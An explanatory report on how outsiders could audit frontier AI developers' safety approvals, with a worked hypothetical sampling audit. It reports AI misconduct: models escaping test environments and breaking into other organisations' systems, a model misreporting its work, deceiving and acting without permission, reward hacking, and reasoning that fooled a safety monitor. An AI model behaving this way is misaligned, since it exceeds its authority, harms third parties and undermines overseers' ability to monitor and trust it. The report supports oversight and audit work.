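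The inspector can also have somebody check a random sample of the approved plans again. If ten of the 200 were bad, a sample of 59 would have only a 3% chance of missing them all. A clean sample would be good evidence that few bad plans got through, but it would not show whether the manager or her staff deserved the credit. She might have approved 200 good plans without reading any of them, and nobody would find out until her staff began to send her bad ones. Planting three plans with serious faults would show whether she notices such faults.

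## AI developers' safety decisions: what is recorded and who may audit it

A frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, also makes decisions that an outsider might want to check from the files. It must approve the start of a *training run*, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model. It decides whether its own staff may use the model, and later whether customers may. Managers sometimes allow an exception to a safety rule, and before a release they have to accept the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

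Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from *safety frameworks*, in which developers describe the capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them and what they will do if they find them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one. A framework, like a local authority's procedures manual, is evidence of how a company intends to decide, but not of what its staff did on a particular day.

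### Who approves a model

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether its plans can go ahead, under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy and interprets it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

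Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group review test results and safeguards and make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

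| Decision | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing training | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions | The framework applies during development only if OpenAI foresees severe risk before release |
| Internal use | The same officer approves "relevant" deployments | The advisory group reviews AI agents that substantially extend what AI can do |
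| Release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or designee, on the group's advice |
| Departing from planned safeguards | Anthropic reports noteworthy cases, usually in its next risk report | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without them, but must announce it |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Chief executive and officer, plus the board and Trust in the case described above | Chief executive or designee |

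These rules are least clear about the decision to start an ordinary training run, although that decision commits the company to the most spending and leads to the model that everyone later has to make safe.

OpenAI's safety rules may have changed since 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was in preparation. OpenAI had expected to update the rules before any of its models reached the highest capability level, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed the company's Astra model at that level for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and another before external release. Staff may take the results to the advisory group, which suggests that some models advance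 without going to the group.

Google DeepMind is less specific about which individuals approve decisions. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which has since been revised, left approval to corporate bodies such as an AGI Safety Council. Across the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found a dedicated executive risk officer described in detail only at Anthropic, with a similar role mentioned at G42, Cohere and Microsoft. An auditor at Google DeepMind might therefore have to start by asking who has the authority to approve a decision.

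### What the companies write down

Anthropic's main record is the risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. It sets out test results, safeguards and the company's reasons for believing that the benefits of its models justify the risks. The board and the Trust receive the report along with the internal feedback on the draft, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted final version. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

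Each report must also cover Anthropic's decisions since the previous report to use such models internally. Anthropic must explain how it made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable given what it has learned. This is useful, but it judges a decision partly by later information, so an auditor would also want to see what the approvers knew when they made the decision.

OpenAI produces a capabilities report and a safeguards report for the models its framework covers, and it records the advisory group's decision and reasoning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, adds a documented justification for accepting the remaining risk, which has to include foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions would be particularly useful to an auditor, who could check whether any had occurred and,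 if so, whether anyone had reconsidered the approval.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind keeps a sign-off log, a single record of who approved each safety-relevant step, when, on what evidence and with what conditions. Each may well have one, or may have the same information scattered across minutes, emails and software tickets. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". Its policy does not mention approvals among the things to log.

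The documents also leave gaps in the record. The *Preparedness Framework* requires a record of the advisory group's reasoning, but not of the leadership's. If the chief executive overruled the group, the file might contain a full account of the group's argument but nothing on why the chief executive rejected it. The justification in the newer framework should help, but only for the models that framework covers.

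A model that a company considers outside its safety framework may never have a file. At OpenAI, the advisory group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. Anthropic decides whether an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed, and which departures from its safeguards are noteworthy enough to report. Such decisions can keep cases out of the records, as when staff at children's services close a call without making a referral. To check them, an auditor needs a list of all the company's models, including those it decided not to assess.

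Anthropic has one record that could reveal missing approvals. Staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company documents each report and its findings. The board receives an update every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. An auditor could check whether the decision behind each substantiated report was approved.

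### Which rule applied on the day

An auditor can test compliance only against a rule that staff could have broken. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. If a company promises to call in outside testers "as appropriate" and calls in none, an auditor can hardly record a deviation.

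Developers also change the rules often, and they don't always disclose the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. In 64% of cases, a reader of that account would not have learned which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a change counts as disclosed whenever the account at least mentions that type of commitment. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to identify these changes than ones that strengthened a commitment.

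These figures depend heavily on judgement about what counts as a material change. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, and no second person coded them independently. The study does not show that developers hid anything, because readers could usually compare the two texts. Anthropic makes that comparison easy for its main policy by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision.

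Changes to Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which it wrote for legal purposes, are harder to trace. The framework lists the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has removed the three earlier texts from its website. An auditor testing a decision from March 2026 against the framework would have to ask Anthropic for the wording. A sign-off log could avoid this problem if every entry identified the version of the rules that the approver applied and included a stored copy.

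### Procedure and substance at Anthropic

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its policy. Stelling and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the company limited this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since, but the July version contains the same limit. The reviewer can check whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a risk report and whether the board received it, but does not have to assess whether approving it was the right decision.

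Checking only whether Anthropic followed its procedures reveals less about safety under the current policy than it did under the old one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Somebody checking only procedure could therefore learn something about safety by comparing a model's level with its safeguards. The current policy relies more on written arguments that the risks are acceptable, and a poor argument can go through every required step. Anthropic's reason for the change is that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests and safeguards will be needed, which is probably true.

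The new policy provides for a second kind of outside review, which covers substance. The reviewers receive the risk report with almost no redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the strength of its reasoning, any key claims they dispute and how to reduce the risks further. They also say whether the redactions in the public version are justified. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice.

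Anthropic has to hold such a review only if the report covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that outsiders cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. Since Anthropic changed the policy in April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, although the results may stay private. The company describes the practice as an experiment and says it will work towards making it routine.

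A full review of this kind still examines Anthropic's written case for its decision. The company expects to answer follow-up questions, but the policy gives reviewers no right to see meeting notes, earlier drafts or raw test results. A capable reviewer could find a flaw in the argument, but would find it much harder to discover whether the approvers had relied on it or whether staff had written it to support a decision already made. Because risk reports cover models that are already in use, some of the reasoning may date from after the release.

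### An auditor on the company's payroll

Companies in other industries employ internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers could do the same. Most seem not to have planned for it, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored zero for involving internal audit.

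Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance. Release approvals belong mainly to governance. Governance audits cost the least and interfere least with the work, and their findings stay valid longest because the people with authority to decide change less often than the models do. However, a company with good paperwork can still have bad engineering. Equifax, a credit-rating company, had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it left known weaknesses in its software unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

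The paper uses four categories of information, taken from earlier work by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, to decide what auditors should see. The last column of this table applies the categories to the approval of a model's release.

| Kind of information | Examples | What it could show about an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who had the authority to approve the release |
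| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, test methods | Which steps and evidence the approver should have required |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | How people made the decision, and whether they skipped a step |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, computer code, model weights | Whether the evidence was accurate and complete |

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Developers therefore have good reason to restrict technical information. Gomez and colleagues consider this information less critical for governance audits than for the other two kinds of audit.

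An auditor can check whether the authorised person signed without any technical information, but needs at least some to judge whether the signature was justified. Suppose a test team runs a dangerous-capability test five times and reports only the four reassuring results. The approver reads the summary and reasonably agrees to the release. An auditor who reads the same summary will agree too. The auditor could find the fifth result only in the test logs, and would not need the model weights to do so.

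The paper suggests limiting the danger of giving auditors access by having them work in a secure room on the company's premises, or by restricting how much they may look at and for how long. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had restricted access of this kind when it examined the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models.

Internal auditors have the same weakness as the reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, because their employer benefits from a good result. Reporting to the board of directors helps, though its members may also prefer good news. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief auditor bring in outside specialists. This adds independence only if the specialists can see the evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR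 relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions and mostly did not inspect the sensitive evidence behind them.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), a group of more than 40 researchers, propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors examine each developer as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. They argue that an auditor who assesses one product correctly can still misjudge the company, because employees may use a more capable version of a model with few restrictions even when the public version has excellent safeguards. Auditors therefore have to understand who is responsible for what, how staff produce the documents and what incentives the writers have.

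The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | What auditors see of the company's decisions | Example of a conclusion | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Written statements, some interviews and limited information about decisions on one system | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
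| AAL-2, moderate: months | Decision records, release checklists, records of escalated concerns, interviews across departments | The company followed its release procedure for this deployment | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Any decision, and internal messages about safety | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
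| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

AAL-1 offers little help in judging approvals, because auditors spend most of their effort testing the model and largely accept what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues still recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 around $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and funders invested soon.

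AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors read a company's approval records in any depth. They also repeat a sample of the company's own tests and interview staff to see how practice differs from policy. But the conclusion in the table is only that the company followed its procedure for one deployment. To conclude that the company usually makes sound release decisions, auditors would have to look at more decisions and assess the reasoning in them. At AAL-2 they also assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Any judgement from case files depends on both assumptions, and the company has some control over whether they hold.

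At AAL-3, auditors would review major training runs, deployments and safety exceptions as they happen, so they could grade a decision before knowing its outcome, and staff would have no time to tidy the file. But an auditor who watches every approval for years may come to share the approvers' assumptions or feel partly responsible for their decisions. To guard against this, the proposal sets stricter rules on independence, including that someone other than the developer must pay for the audit.

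If a company refuses to hand over records without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, much as financial auditors count a lost document as a deviation. For the highest levels of assurance, they also suggest checking random samples of logs to detect selective disclosure. Both safeguards would be useful at AAL-2 too, because companies also choose what to hand over at that level.

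### What the law requires

Illinois has the most direct audit requirement among these laws. Its SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit covers the section of the law that also requires developers to publish a safety framework. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

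An auditor who tests compliance will presumably need to see approval records where the framework requires an approval. But the clause does not cover whether the approvals were wise. It could even discourage developers from making precise commitments, because one that commits to less is less likely to be found in breach. An auditor can reduce this problem by reporting which parts of a framework were too vague to test.

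California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models, but it does not require an annual outside audit. If they change the framework materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Without an auditor, the state may learn that an approval was missing only from employees or after a visible accident.

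As drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Such rules could improve audits, but they would not by themselves entitle an auditor to see a company's approval records. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's report on the final text. GovAI lists it with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act among the laws that build on developers' safety frameworks.

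The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send their frameworks, and each update, to the EU's AI Office. They must also ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators test what a model can do, which doesn't require them to see who approved its release.

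A separate commitment in the code comes closer to auditing decisions. Companies must make somebody responsible for assessing whether their risk management works and reporting to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets the company choose how to organise this, so the work could stay entirely in-house. OpenAI says it will assess its own *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year and draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the European code, but it does not promise to publish the findings.

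In September 2026, six US technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so the auditor's access will depend largely on what each company agrees to.

### Evaluators in the developers' offices

The companies' recent pledges could give outsiders much better access than most of these laws do. After METR's first projects inside Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting *embedded evaluators*. These are independent experts who usually work in the developer's offices and have similar access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. Amodei said they are key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam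 Altman, then made a similar commitment.

The first two projects were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to give a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

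These projects show that outsiders can find real problems once they have inside access, but neither project audited approvals. The investigators at OpenAI examined how the agents behaved, not who had authorised the test or whether that person had good reason to think the restrictions would hold.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments start by examining how internal agents are monitored, how they are restricted, and whether models have acquired harmful tendencies. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and serious concerns that it failed to resolve would go to its board. It would have to give the evaluators a reason for refusing any request for information.

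Evaluators could reach many approval decisions through the second area on that list, although approvals are not listed separately. Someone who gives an agent access to the open internet, or lifts a restriction so that a test can run, is making an exception to a safety rule. The technical system records the change whether or not anyone filled in a form, so evaluators can see it and ask for the matching approval. They could then find exceptions that nobody had approved. The pledges would be much more useful if the contracts behind them gave evaluators an explicit right to the approval records, including the evidence the approver had seen.

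## Sampling an AI developer's safety sign-off log

No real sign-off log is open to the public, so the audit worked through below is hypothetical. An invented developer has kept such a log for a year and lets an outside auditor read it. The log has 20,312 entries of three kinds:

- 12 approvals of training runs and releases. The developer worked on four models. For each one it decided whether to start training, whether to continue after a safety check halfway through, and whether to release the model.
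- 300 exceptions to safety procedure, such as letting a team test a model with its safeguards switched off.
- 20,000 routine access approvals, most of which allowed one employee to use a particular model or set of data.

A random sample of 100 entries from the whole log would contain about 98 routine approvals and have only a 6% chance of including any of the 12 major ones, so the auditor treats the three kinds separately.

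### How many entries to read

The auditor reads all 12 major approvals. If two of them were unsound, a random sample of four would miss both 42% of the time (10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9). The auditor would have to read nine to bring that chance below 5%. If only one were unsound, even a sample of 11 would miss it 8% of the time. These decisions could also do the most damage, so there is little reason to leave any out.

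Reading all 300 exceptions would take too long, so the auditor starts with 60 chosen at random. If all 60 are sound, up to 13 of the 300 could still be unsound, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to two, the auditor would have to read 189 in total and find them all sound.

For the 20,000 access approvals, finding no errors in 59 entries rules out only an error rate of about 5% or more, so nearly 1,000 approvals could still be bad. Ruling out a rate of 0.1%, or 20 bad approvals, requires about 2,800 entries with no errors. Checking them at five minutes each would take one person about six weeks.

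A computer can check every entry, rather than just a sample, for an authorised approver, an expiry date and proof that the employee had completed the required training. But it can't easily determine whether the employee needed the access, so the auditor reads the 59 sampled entries to judge this and to confirm that the automated check works.

| Kind of entry | In the log | Read at random | Also chosen for risk | What a clean random sample leaves possible (95% confidence) |
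|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and release approvals | 12 | All 12 | – | No unread entries |
| Exceptions to safety procedure | 300 | 60 | 40 | Up to 13 unsound |
| Routine access approvals | 20,000 | 59 | 200 | Nearly 1,000 unsound |

### Choosing some entries for their risk

A single mistaken access approval could let an outsider steal a model. If the log contained exactly one such approval, the random sample of 59 would have a 0.3% chance of including it, and the sample of 2,800 would have only a 14% chance. The auditor also needs targeted selection to look for errors that are both rare and severe, because a random sample large enough to find them would be impractical to review.

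The auditor decides in advance which features make an entry risky, such as access by an outside organisation, an unreleased model, missing safeguards, a connection to the internet, or permission to copy model weights. A search for these features finds 200 access approvals and 40 exceptions, and the auditor reads them all. The search should use data from the permission system, because staff may have described a risky request as routine. The auditor reports these results separately and leaves them out of the error rate calculated from the random sample.

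Dismissed warnings also belong on the list, because each dismissal is a safety decision that a log limited to formal approvals would omit. In spring 2026, Anthropic used automated monitors to look for faults in training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. A faulty environment can reward the model for cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cases in which human reviewers dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

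### Checking that the log is complete

The auditor also starts from records outside the log and looks for the matching approvals. Released models are the easiest place to begin, but an auditor who starts only from those will miss any models the developer has trained but not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists four unreleased Anthropic models, three that finished training between July and October 2026 and one from 2022.

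Computing jobs are a better starting point because it is hard to do a large training run without leaving a record in the system that allocates the chips. The auditor takes every job above a set size and a random sample of smaller ones, in case somebody split a large run into several jobs. If the developer rents its computers, the auditor can also check the supplier's bills, which the developer does not control. For access approvals, the auditor compares the log with the permissions active in the system.

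Incidents are the third starting point. For each one, the auditor asks who had approved the activity and what they knew at the time.

In the hypothetical audit, the computing records contain five large training runs, but the log covers only four. The fifth used different data to restart a failed run. The team had assumed that the original approval still applied, and perhaps it did, but nobody had decided whether it did.

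### What to look for in an entry

The auditor looks for four things in each entry. The table gives invented examples from the approval of a release.

| What the auditor looks for | An entry with little to check | An entry the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available at the time | "Safety tests reviewed" | Stored results, with the date and the exact version of the model |
| Dissent | "All concerns resolved" | A named researcher's objection that the tests were too short, and the approver's reply |
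| Conditions, and whether staff met them | "Subject to monitoring" | Monitoring to start before the first customer gets access, with a named owner and the date it began |
| What would have changed the answer | Blank | Refuse if the model completes more than two of 20 dangerous tasks |

The auditor finds two unsound decisions among the 12. In one, the approver relied on tests of a version two weeks older than the model the company released. In the other, the approver allowed a training run to continue on condition that engineers first repaired a security weakness, but they repaired it nine days after the run resumed. Both entries had the right signature, so a compliance test that checked only for signatures would have passed them.

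A stored result also has to support the conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. An auditor could criticise a log entry in the same way without showing that the decision was wrong.

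The last row of the table is useful only if the approver sets the limit before seeing the results. Otherwise, the approver can set the limit just above the model's score. The auditor should therefore check when the limit first appeared in writing.

Of the 60 exceptions in the random sample, three are unsound. That suggests about 15 among the 300, though the 95% interval runs from 4 to 39. All three were renewals of temporary exceptions, so the auditor reads all 50 renewals in the log and finds that 14 are unsound. The software let staff renew an exception with one click, without seeing the original reason for it. Fixing that will probably do more good than criticising the 14 approvers.

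### Deciding a few cases again

The auditor can ask experts to make a few of the decisions again, without telling them what the developer decided. Two decisions to continue training and eight exceptions, all chosen at random, are enough to try the method.

1. Someone who will not grade the entries collects the original evidence for each, including raw test results and objections that staff sent by message.
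2. That person removes the decision, the written reasons, the names and everything dated after the decision.
3. Two experts separately choose to approve, approve with conditions or refuse. They also write down what would change their minds.
4. The auditor compares their answers with each other and with the developer's, and only then shows them the full entry.

Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate. But if the experts nearly always agree with each other and both refuse four requests that the developer approved, the auditor has good reason to find out why.

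Release decisions are the hardest to review blind, because experts in the field will know that the company released the model and may know what happened next. Few outsiders will have heard of an internal exception, and decisions to continue training are usually little known too.

Outside reviewers have already re-judged some real decisions, though not blind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models that existed on 15 July. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. A single mark of "agree" would have hidden that difference, so the experts in the hypothetical audit should record an answer on each threshold as well as on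 the final decision.

METR knew Anthropic's answer when it began its review. That may have made METR more likely to agree, or made it look harder for something to dispute. A blind review would remove both possibilities.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments were online. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the outside firm that built the environments. Neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The models were running without the safeguards that protect the public versions,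 which is normal in such tests.

Anthropic began that review because OpenAI had just disclosed its own incident involving Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the first day, 23 July, and notified the organisations on 27 July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Two of them had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

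The disclosure leaves out who approved the evaluations, what evidence they saw and whether Anthropic treated the missing safeguards as an exception to a rule, so any account of what a log would have contained is conjecture.

If a log like the hypothetical one had existed, and a single exception had covered all of Irregular's tests, a random sample of 60 out of 300 would have had a 20% chance of including it. If each of the three incidents had had a separate exception, the chance of including at least one would have been about 49%. Targeted selection would have found all of these exceptions, because a model without safeguards in another company's environment has two of the risky features.

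An auditor who found the entry would also have needed to ask for proof. Both companies believed that the environment was isolated, so an honest approver would have written that it was, and an auditor who graded only the written reasons would probably have passed the entry. One who asked for proof might have found a dated test of the connection, or nothing at all. Anthropic has said that careful checks of every route to the internet before the evaluations would have helped, so proof was probably missing or inadequate, but the public account doesn't confirm this. In the spring, an auditor could at best have reported that nobody could show the environment was sealed. That finding would have been valuable because testing the connection in response would have taken little effort.

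Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, to state in writing which systems the model may approach, and to monitor the tests as they run. An auditor could check these steps fairly easily by comparing the date of each verification with the start of the first test.

The search for the incidents also shows that a random sample is likely to miss a rare and severe error unless the sample is very large. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. A 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. Before the incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

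Even the list of 141,006 runs was incomplete, because the AI agents Anthropic used to find runs that might have had internet access missed some. While collecting records for METR in August, the company discovered the omission and then a fourth incident, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it had widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

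That result is only partly reassuring. If the four known incidents are treated as a test of the search, finding all four shows with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 47% of such incidents. The real figure may be much higher, but Anthropic knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model fell short of the company's standards. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

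Jain said the model had improved in another respect and was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the choice as between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authority. Both qualities are desirable, and a good log entry would explain how the company traded one off against the other.

The public reports give the reasons for the decision but don't identify who made it. They also leave out whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, whether anyone argued for release, and whether staff may still use the model internally.

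An auditor could learn about this decision only if the log included refusals and withdrawn requests. If it listed only approvals, OpenAI would appear never to have refused a request. If the log does have an entry for the decision, the auditor would first need to establish when the company set the standard that the model missed. Jain's remark that it "didn't quite meet the bar" implies that there was a standard, and one set before the tests would be better evidence of judgement than one chosen afterwards.

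The auditor should also read the entry for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The auditor should check whether OpenAI had that result when it approved the release, and whether it applied the same standard to both models. There may be a good reason for the different outcomes, such as narrower access or stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

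A refusal just before a planned release is better evidence of a working safety process than a long run of approvals, because the company has to give something up. But one refusal can't show how the company treats less prominent requests. OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny at the time, so the test results may not have been the only influence on its decision.

On 20 September, a different model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. A log could help explain the delay if it recorded who received the alert, who had the authority to stop the run and what they did in the meantime. Staff may have spent those hours investigating a doubtful signal or looking for someone senior enough to decide.

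### Why AI logs are difficult to audit

Twelve decisions are limited evidence of how a developer will decide in future. Even if all 12 were sound, the process could still go wrong up to 22% of the time. The decisions are also linked, because the people who decided to release a model probably relied on the same tests and assumptions as those who let its training continue. If the three decisions about each model are either all sound or all unsound, the auditor has only four independent cases, and the figure rises to 53%.

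Some important decisions about a model may not look like approvals. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model and resumed from an earlier version, because the model had learned to exploit the way its work was scored. Anyone judging the later release would want to know about that episode, but a search for new training runs could miss it. The auditor should therefore read all the decisions about a model as one case.

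Methods can also change partway through the year. Last spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. Approvals from March and June would therefore come from different review processes. If the hypothetical developer had made a similar change, the auditor would have to divide the 300 exceptions by date. With 75 exceptions in each quarter and 15 in each quarterly sample, if the auditor found no unsound exceptions in a quarter's sample, there could still be up to 12 in that quarter, or 16%.

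AI may draft the reasons in the log, and the auditor may be tempted to use another AI system to read them. In its investigation, Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. The monitor would have missed one of the incidents because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when they saw the evidence without that reasoning. This is a good argument for removing the written reasons before a person or an AI re-performs a decision.

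Anthropic's staff were also too trusting at first, writing in July that the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written. Its researchers had re-run the model with altered evidence and found that clearer signs of a real system made little difference to what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Auditors can test an AI tool that recommends approvals in the same way, by changing a fact in an old request and checking whether the tool's recommendation changes or only its explanation.

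Confidentiality limits what auditors can read and what they can publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the company's written case can do little to test whether it is complete. For the separate review of AI-assisted research, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. It found that the public report "overall understates" how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, and one of the company's founders acknowledged that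 this made METR's work harder to check.

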